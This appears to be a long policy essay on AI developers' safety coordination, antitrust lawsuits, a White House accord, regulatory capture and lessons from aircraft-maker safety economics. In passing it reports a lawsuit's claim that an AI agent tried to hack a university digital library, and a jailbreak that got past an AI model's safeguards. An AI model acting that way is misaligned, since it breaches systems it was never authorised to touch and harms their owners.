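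He recognized the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that soon afterwards Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison supports sharing findings and setting standards, but aviation companies don't normally agree to delay each other's new aircraft.

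### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and seek triple damages and an injunction.

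The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' favourable replies as acceptance. A precedent for this is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter, addressed to all of them, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Most of the restrictions went into effect. The Supreme Court held that competitors who knowingly accept such an invitation have conspired, even if they had no prior agreement among themselves.

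But the distributors knew exactly what to do and did it, whereas Amodei named no date, maximum speed or model to delay. A rival could praise the essay and carry on as before, and OpenAI's pause from September 20 seems to have been a response to its own security failure. The talks that Lehane disclosed are better evidence of coordination, but he said they were about safety and didn't name SpaceXAI as a participant. The case looks weak on the public evidence, and the plaintiffs will also struggle to show what they lost, because nobody knows how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

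The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver showed the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. This seems unfair to Amodei, since asking for permission can equally be a sign that a company hasn't yet done anything. If courts accepted the argument, developers would learn not to raise antitrust concerns in public.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the fears about safety are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they don't have to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself says that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when its purpose is to restrict competition.

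In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs sued the same four companies and Meta, alleging that the developers have been too careless. The incidents they cite include an AI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. A developer could lose both cases without facing contradictory orders, because one court could forbid it to agree on a slowdown with its rivals while the other ordered it to improve its own controls.

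### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

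- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility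 for safety. The text mentions possible eventual laws or regulations.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so it carries much less antitrust risk than a pause, but by Gan's analysis it also does little to slow the race. A company could adopt all four layers by itself. The promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices needs care, because the American carmakers coordinated their delay through joint committees. Published minutes and a government lawyer at the meetings would make such coordination harder.

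The president's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust liability if a meeting led to an unlawful agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their conduct. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity and they had not followed that procedure.

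By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation and on what Anthropic could do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps. Legislation and unilateral action both avoid an agreement between competitors. Published findings from evaluators at every developer would also support tacit restraint.

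### What a six-month pause would do

A full pause, which Amodei doesn't want, is a useful test of the law because it is the clearest case of developers competing less for the sake of safety. Suppose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to stop training more capable models for six months but kept selling their existing ones. Outside evaluators would check that nobody was training in secret.

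A joint pause would benefit the public if safety researchers used the time well, but customers would wait longer for better models. The developers would avoid the risk of falling behind each other and might save a lot of money, although long-term contracts would limit the savings. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about six times its adjusted operating profit on compute for research and future models. Four developers that cared nothing about safety could therefore find a joint pause attractive.

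A pause in training need not raise prices. In the earlier example, two developers each sold 10 million hours of AI work at $20. If the pause freed enough chips for each to sell another million hours, the price would fall to $18. Each would take in $198 million instead of $200 million, so they would be better off if both left the chips idle. But a developer that did so alone would take in only $190 million. Competition would therefore lower the price of existing models, unless the agreement also covered the freed chips. In that case, the developers could keep the price at $20, which would make the pause an ordinary cartel.

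The leaders would also risk losing their advantage, since open-weight developers three months behind could catch up halfway through the pause. A pause among the leaders is therefore a poor way to protect a cartel unless it also binds the followers. Binding them would make the pause safer, but also more useful to a company that only wanted to protect its position.

A measure narrower than a fixed six-month pause might achieve much of the benefit. Alaga and Schuett propose stopping work only on models similar to one that has failed a test, and letting that work resume once developers have dealt with the danger. A fixed pause would stop even a developer whose models passed every test. Such a pause would be easier to justify if the danger came from the general speed of progress, or if the tests couldn't be trusted to detect the danger.

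### Guidance, an exemption or neither

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports unnamed antitrust experts' views on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special legal protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies.

Those who think existing law is good enough say that courts can already tell useful cooperation from a cartel. One suggested leaving safety to a standard-setting organization. This is plausible for shared tests, but existing law would probably rule out the six-month pause. Some defenders of existing law would accept that. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the right response to dangerous AI is regulation in advance, not an exception to antitrust law. The developers could lawfully lobby for such regulation together, but it would come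 too late if Congress took two years to act and the danger was one year away.

Guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry on the subject. They could say they will judge safety testing and shared findings under the rule of reason. A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan.

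Neither would make the pause safe for the developers, because, as Felstead notes, federal agencies' decisions about whom to sue don't bind state attorneys general. They don't bind private plaintiffs either, so guidance would not have prevented the *Buist* suit. One of the Chamber's experts prefers guidance to a statute partly because agencies can easily withdraw it, but that would be a serious drawback for a developer three months into a pause.

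A statutory exemption could protect the pause from all these lawsuits. Congress has two models to build on:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research the benefit of the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.
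- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff follows the second model. It would create a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. By September it had reportedly become part of a defence bill. The exemption would help developers warn each other, but as described it wouldn't cover a pause.

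The president may already have another tool in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a government-approved voluntary agreement for national defence. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricts competition less would not serve the purpose. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow an industry down would be a big departure, and Trump has dismissed the calls for AI restrictions.

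Sceptics think any exemption would be cover for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently winning. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The carmakers' smog agreement supports this warning, and developers have a motive to collude because slowing down could save them money on research.

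This objection is stronger against broad exemptions than narrow ones. A general right to coordinate on safety would be easy to abuse. An exemption for one six-month pause could exclude agreements on prices, customers and the use of chips freed by the pause. It could also require independent evaluators to publish their findings, and end automatically unless Congress renewed it. Developers would find it much harder to run a cartel under those conditions, though they would still benefit from spending less on research.

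A law requiring the pause would be better than an exemption. Companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring, and a law could bind a developer that refused to join, which an exemption can't do. Guidance is probably enough for sharing findings and testing each other's models. The case for an exemption is strongest if the danger is urgent and Congress is willing to permit a pause but not to require one.

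## Would safety regulation protect the public or the incumbents?

A law can slow every developer at once without any agreement among them, but developers will try to influence what it requires. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves an industry's firms rather than the public. This could happen in AI in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### How firms capture regulators

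In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries tend to get the regulation they want because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule would cost 100 million customers $10 a year each and raise the profits of four developers by $200 million each. Hardly any customer would spend a day fighting the rule to save $10, while each developer could spend millions lobbying for it and still make money. If 400 developers shared the same gain, each would get only $2 million and be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. An oligopoly is therefore better placed to win favourable rules than a fragmented industry, as long as its members want the same rules.

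Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, officially to protect the roads. States tended to set stricter limits where railways mostly carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) showed that a firm can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In the earlier pricing example, two developers each sell 10 million hours of AI work at $20 an hour and make $100 million in profit. If a new rule adds $1 an hour to the first developer's costs and $5 to the second's, the price in the Cournot model rises to $22. The first developer then sells 11 million hours and its profit rises to $121 million, while its rival's profit falls to $49 million.

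Fixed compliance costs help incumbents by keeping newcomers out. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% from one with sales of $50 million. In the example with two developers, adding a third with the same costs per hour would reduce the price to $17.50 and each developer's profit to about $56 million. If the newcomer had other fixed costs of $40 million, it would enter and make $16 million. The extra $20 million would turn that into a loss, so it would stay out. Each incumbent would then earn $80 million after paying for compliance, about $24 million more than if there were no compliance costs and the newcomer had entered.

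A $20 million cost wouldn't stop anyone who could afford to compete at the frontier, where developers spend billions on computing. It matters more to smaller developers behind the frontier, if the law covers them. Some rules could also exclude open-weight developers of any size. A duty to monitor every user is manageable for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but impossible for one that lets people download them.

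Regulators also depend on developers for information and staff. A developer knows far more than any official about how its unreleased models behave, and many of the people qualified to check its claims work for a developer or might want to. An official who hears only the industry's side can be captured without receiving a favour. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and nine mentioned the industry's control over information.

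Finally, a government that relies on a few suppliers may be reluctant to punish them. If an agency splits its AI work equally among its suppliers, suspending one would stop half of that work if there are two suppliers, but only a tenth if there are ten. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) adds that a few developers with nearly identical technology would have the same vulnerabilities, so switching suppliers might not help.

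Market concentration makes regulation more necessary but also harder to do well. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) warns of strategic lobbying and regulatory capture, but still calls for regulators to set safety standards, because customers with few alternatives have less power to discipline a seller.

### Asking to be restrained

Developers may also ask for rules because competition makes them less careful than they would like to be. If each could gain by skipping tests while the others ran them, but all would earn more if everyone tested, a law requiring the tests would raise every developer's profits without shutting anyone out of the market.

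A developer's general call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives. Its positions on particular rules are more informative. The table shows the positions we would expect from a developer with each of three aims.

| Evidence | Excluding rivals | Escaping a race | Avoiding regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that cost the developer itself most | Opposes them | May support them if rivals must also comply | Opposes them |
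| Exemptions for small firms | Opposes them | Accepts them unless exempt firms could build dangerous models | Accepts them, and seeks one for itself |
| Lobbying on details in private | Asks for requirements that rivals will struggle to meet | Asks for effective enforcement | Asks for shorter reviews and lower penalties |

None of these tests is decisive. A developer that already publishes its safety plans loses little from a law that makes everyone publish them, whether it cares about safety or just wants to give its rivals more work. Companies can also have several aims at once.

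### Positions on particular laws

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A $20 million compliance cost would be 4% of revenue for a company at that threshold, and a start-up with sales of $50 million would avoid most of that cost. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and its endorsement is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out start-ups. But Anthropic had first published a safety framework in 2023, so the law required little new work from it. OpenAI wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements.

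A stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, is a better test because it would have cost developers more. It would have required yearly outside audits and precautions before training. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, the developer most sympathetic to regulation, also wanted a weaker bill, and asked legislators to limit the state's power to penalize developers before any harm had happened. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

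New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support while asking for a federal law. Earlier that year, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had complained that the bill's fines could endanger smaller companies. An incumbent trying to exclude those companies would have had no reason to object, although a large firm that wants lower fines for itself could also cite concern for small firms.

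Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and so did Mistral, a much smaller French developer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the code were mainly a barrier to entry, we would expect Mistral to have refused and Meta to have signed.

There is also some evidence of private lobbying. Documents obtained by Time magazine show that in 2022 OpenAI urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, a category with stricter rules. In May 2023, its chief executive told the US Senate that AI needed regulation. A company can consistently want some rules and oppose others, but OpenAI was asking the EU for lighter treatment of its own products.

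The clearest disagreement is about federal pre-emption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for protection from state rules, while Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill, and President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. Pre-emption with a strict federal standard would give developers a common rule, but a freeze without such a standard would leave them mostly unregulated.

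These positions are more consistent with trying to avoid regulation than with trying to exclude small firms. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it has supported several laws that its competitors resisted. Its record is consistent with wanting to escape the race, but most of those laws would have placed little burden on it, so its support doesn't show how much it would sacrifice for safety.

### Lobbying and election spending

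Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Both figures were similar to recent years. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

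These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic spent about two cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue. The totals also don't show whether a company asked for stricter rules or weaker ones.

Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), favours lighter regulation. It and its affiliated groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. Its main donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

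Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, as WYSU (2026) reports. By late June, groups campaigning for lighter regulation had spent about $22 million on elections, while groups campaigning for more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). The spending had little apparent effect across 35 elections.

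The industry is therefore funding both sides of the debate over regulation, which makes Stigler's theory harder to apply. A small group of firms can organize easily, but they can't join to buy favorable rules if they want different ones. Investors in many start-ups have good reason to oppose costly rules, while a leading developer may gain from them. Neither side's spending proves that its donors are insincere.

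### The pre-release access scheme

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on frontier models. It directs the head of the National Security Agency to use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones to cover. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

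*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days for review and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. They were asking for a weaker review rather than a higher barrier for rivals. A month's delay could cost a leading developer hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Followers whose models fall below the threshold would face no such delay, so the scheme as written gives the leaders little protection from them.

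Ten days after the signing, the government acted against one of those leaders, Anthropic. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer.

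The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough.

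The government lifted the controls after about two and a half weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos before then. This fits the idea that governments find it hard to do without a leading supplier, but these companies and agencies were also the users least likely to worry the officials who imposed the controls.

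OpenAI was more careful with its next release, GPT-5.6. On June 26 it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after officials approved in July. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems right, because although developers may be free to ignore the framework, they have seen how quickly the government can take a model off the market.

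The episode is strong evidence against a simple theory in which the largest companies control their regulators. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it still couldn't prevent the order. On the day it lost its best models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Its support for a power that could badly hurt Anthropic suggests motives beyond self-interest, but a company facing an unexplained ban would prefer a statutory process in any case.

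Rivals may still have helped bring about the ban. Axios reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called officials before the ban. A company that persuades the government to remove a rival's product raises that rival's costs more effectively than any compliance rule. But Amazon also stood to lose, because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to officials on a call arranged for another purpose. Without knowing who the other callers were and what they said, it is impossible to tell whether they were warning officials of a danger or trying to hurt a competitor.

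Afterwards, Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to its models. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it hoped would become the basis of rules for the whole industry. Such a scale could be very useful, but it would let four large companies decide which faults count as serious, much as steel companies once tried to decide which conduit was safe.

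### The case against licensing

Critics' best argument against licensing is that a power to block new models will outlast the officials who designed it, and that later officials may use it to reward friends and punish enemies. This could happen even if developers are sincere about safety. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $5 billion and sees a 10% chance that hostile officials will block it. Staying in favour is then worth up to $500 million. The developer might try to do so by making donations or keeping quiet about government misconduct. A start-up would find it harder to match the donations or get officials' attention.

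Events in 2026 make this fear more credible. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that a president could secretly block one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies equally.

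The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already evaluates models before release. Voluntary testing would work well with cooperative developers, but a developer could refuse when a test mattered most. The lack of a licensing law also does not prevent abuse. The government withdrew Anthropic's models under export controls while describing its own scheme as voluntary. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would have limited the government's discretion.

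Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, or none at all. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about this and about rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence from news coverage of AI policy. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News reports are better evidence that companies tried to influence policy than that they succeeded. Still, anyone who opposes safety laws for fear of capture has to consider that a captured legislature might decline to pass any.

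Capture that produces rules excluding competitors mainly harms customers, who pay more and have less choice, while capture that weakens rules mainly endangers outsiders. If the greatest danger is a shared catastrophe, weak rules are probably the worse mistake. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, fewer competitors even make the race safer. But that is a poor reason to let incumbents write the rules, since they could keep out rivals without taking more care themselves.

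### When safety requirements help newcomers

Safety requirements can also make entry easier if they fall mainly on the leader. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and a newcomer that each train an AI system, labeling some of their data to teach performance and the rest to teach safety. Customers choose the system that performs best, but a company suffers reputational damage if its system is too unsafe. The incumbent must meet a stricter standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

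Even with unlimited data, the incumbent can't reach perfect performance, because its safety data pulls the system towards a different goal. In the simplest case, the newcomer has no safety standard to meet and uses all its data for performance. It overtakes the incumbent once its amount of data reaches roughly

*N* = *C* · [(1 − α)²(1 − ρ)]^(−1/ν).

Here α is the share of the incumbent's data that teaches performance, and ρ measures how closely performance and safety agree. The exponent ν is how fast errors fall as data grows, and *C* is a constant. In the paper's settings for language models, ν is about 0.34. If the incumbent halves its safety share from 10% to 5%, the newcomer needs about 59 times as much data as before to overtake it. Relaxing the incumbent's safety standard therefore makes entry much harder.

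If the newcomer also has to meet a safety standard, the data it needs depends on how much looser its standard is than the incumbent's. Halving that difference multiplies the data needed by about 8, or by about 15 or more once the standards are close. Entry is easy in this model because the newcomer is allowed to be less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom.

Azoulay and his co-authors instead expect incumbents' experience with safety to help them satisfy regulators and keep newcomers out. Both views can be right, because a fixed cost for every firm makes it harder for small firms to compete, while a stricter standard for the leader makes it easier. The model in which newcomers gain an advantage leaves out the cost of compute and assumes that safety work makes a system perform worse. If customers want safety, or if the same training improves both safety and performance,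 that advantage shrinks or disappears.

### Designing rules that are harder to capture

An exemption based on revenue protects small firms, but it could also cover a well-funded laboratory that has a dangerous model and few customers. Basing the strictest duties on what a model can do would be safer. The government could then keep the cost of testing from becoming a barrier by running the tests itself and charging developers in proportion to revenue. At 0.1%, a company with sales of $20 billion would pay $20 million, and one with sales of $50 million would pay $50,000.

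Such a levy could also pay for expert staff, so the regulator wouldn't have to rely on what developers choose to tell it. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding and stronger ethics rules. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would make them less eager to please future employers, though it might also discourage good people from joining the regulator. The levy, rather than the developer being checked, should pay evaluators. Aircraft makers' own employees do some of the regulator's certification work, which saves money but divides their loyalties.

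Publishing drafts and companies' comments on them would have revealed who wanted a 14-day review and why. Some test questions have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them. But the law can still require publication of the criteria for blocking a model, the deadline for a decision and the reasons for it, and courts can examine the secret evidence. The same procedure should apply when a competitor reports a problem, and the report should go to the developer as well as the government. Anthropic would then at least have known what it was accused of before it had to take its models offline.

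## Did the aircraft duopoly underinvest in safety?

Boeing and Airbus have built most of the world's large airliners since 1997, when Boeing bought its last big American rival, McDonnell Douglas. Their duopoly has been very stable, and a mistake by either firm can kill hundreds of people, so it is a useful test of the theory.

A firm underinvests in safety if another dollar spent on it would have prevented more than a dollar of harm, and overinvests if its last dollar prevented less than that. Both judgments depend on what the firm could have known at the time. A crash doesn't prove underinvestment, because a careful manufacturer can be unlucky.

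A good safety record doesn't rule out underinvestment. Suppose there is one fatal accident in every 10 million flights, which is close to the real figure, and each accident does $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $200 a flight, so a precaution that halved the risk would be worth $100 a flight, or 67 cents for each of 150 passengers. Makers that skipped it would be underinvesting if it cost $50 a flight, but not if it cost $500.

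Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, sets out the calculation that an airline makes for itself. Let *S* be the chance that a flight avoids a crash, *e*(*S*) the cost of precautions per flight, and *D* what a crash costs the airline, including lost sales. The expected cost per flight is

*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*,

which is lowest when *e*′(*S*) = *D*. An airline that offered less safety than this would only raise its own costs. It will offer more only if passengers pay for it or regulators insist.

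The same reasoning applies to an aircraft maker. The best level of safety investment for society is the one the maker would choose if *D* were the whole harm of a crash, so a maker that bears only part of that harm will underinvest unless customers or regulators make up the difference.

An industry can also spend too much on safety. The Cato Institute points out that if safety measures make flying expensive enough, some travellers will drive instead, and the extra road deaths can exceed the lives saved in the air.

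### Why flying became safer

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. One year's figure can be a matter of luck, but Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, while the number of flights rose by 22%.

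Both makers leave out the worst crash of 2025 because investigators had not yet classified its cause. An Air India Boeing 787 came down just after takeoff, and 260 people died. Including this crash would raise the rate Airbus reports to 0.11. Broader counts are also higher. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which doesn't depend on the makers, gives an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year for 2020–2024.

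The table shows the last available ten-year average for each generation of jet, from Airbus.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (to 1981) |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (to 2008) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation | 0.14 (to 2025) |
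| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 (to 2025) |

Fourth-generation jets are fly-by-wire, which means that computers carry out the pilots' commands and can keep the aircraft within safe limits. The most useful comparison is with the third generation, because both flew in the same decade under the same regulators. The newer jets' fatal accident rate was less than a third of the older jets', although the newer ones may also have flown for richer airlines and from better airports. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

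Better technology doesn't show that aircraft makers had strong incentives to improve safety. From the second generation of aircraft to the third, the rate of fatal crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground fell by 87%, partly because of systems that warn pilots of approaching terrain. An equipment supplier developed the first of these systems, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required them on large airliners in the mid-1970s, after a crash near Washington that killed 92 people.

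Accident investigations also helped, because governments publish the causes of crashes and Airbus can learn from a Boeing crash as easily as Boeing can. Airlines also press makers for safer aircraft, because they lose passengers and aircraft when a design fails. With all these causes operating at once, the accident rate would have fallen whether makers wanted safety or regulators forced it on them. Share prices are more direct evidence of the makers' own incentives.

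### What a crash costs a maker or an airline

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, used stock market data to estimate that aircraft makers lost an average of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits didn't explain all of this loss, so the market itself imposed some of it. But the loss was small compared with the harm a crash can do. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, 100 deaths amount to $100 million of harm, nearly five times the average loss.

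Much of the other research is about airlines. Airlines are insured against most of the direct costs of an accident, but they can't insure against passengers staying away. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after accidents with the demand otherwise expected. It found that accidents had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Shareholders' losses were statistically significant but small compared with the total harm from the accidents. Savage puts the lost demand in this study at 10–15% of one month's traffic.

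More profitable airlines may still be safer, as we would expect if price competition reduces spending on safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, relating each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At early-1980s accident rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

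The main estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual level. The link is stronger when Rose compares each airline with itself over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety. However, the link appears mainly among smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear effect, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely or because they could borrow more easily.

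A later study of 133 American airlines complicates this. It found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. An airline just short of its profit target may be the most tempted to cut corners.

These findings are about airlines, and Boeing's record doesn't fit a simple pattern of poor firms neglecting safety. Boeing earned more than $10 billion in 2018, the year of the first 737 MAX crash, and had been spending billions a year buying back its own shares.

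### Why rivals rarely compete on safety

In theory, two rivals should want to offer different levels of safety, because identical airlines would end up in Bertrand's price war. If one airline is safer, it can charge more to the passengers who care most about safety, while the other sells to the rest at a lower price.

Suppose passengers place values on the difference in safety between two airlines that are spread evenly from $10 to $40, and ignore what the extra safety costs to provide. Under Savage's formulas, the safer airline charges $23.33 above cost and gets 78% of the passengers, while the other charges $6.67 above cost and gets 22%. Both make a profit, but neither would if they were equally safe.

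Mainstream American airlines don't compete on safety, and their safety records are statistically indistinguishable. Savage's explanation is that passengers won't pay for a safer airline because they can't tell which one is safer. Advertising a better crash record might also remind people that aircraft crash and put them off flying. Airlines know far more about aircraft than passengers know about airlines, but a manufacturer still can't prove that a new design is safer until it has made millions of flights.

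Customers do react when a fault becomes visible. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) studied eight nonfatal events in the first half of 2024, comparing share prices with those predicted from the wider market's movements. In the three trading days around January 5, when a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, Boeing's shares fell 5.95% more than expected, while Airbus gained 4.35% and the Brazilian maker Embraer 1.56%. Boeing was then worth roughly $150 billion, so the fall cost its shareholders around $9 billion.

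Investors therefore expected customers to move to Boeing's rivals rather than lose trust in aircraft generally, and the risk of losing customers to a rival gives a maker good reason to be careful. But some of the fall probably reflected what investors expected regulators to do. The average fall of 3.69% over all eight events is also less reliable than it looks, because three of the events happened within five days, so the study partly counts the same fall more than once.

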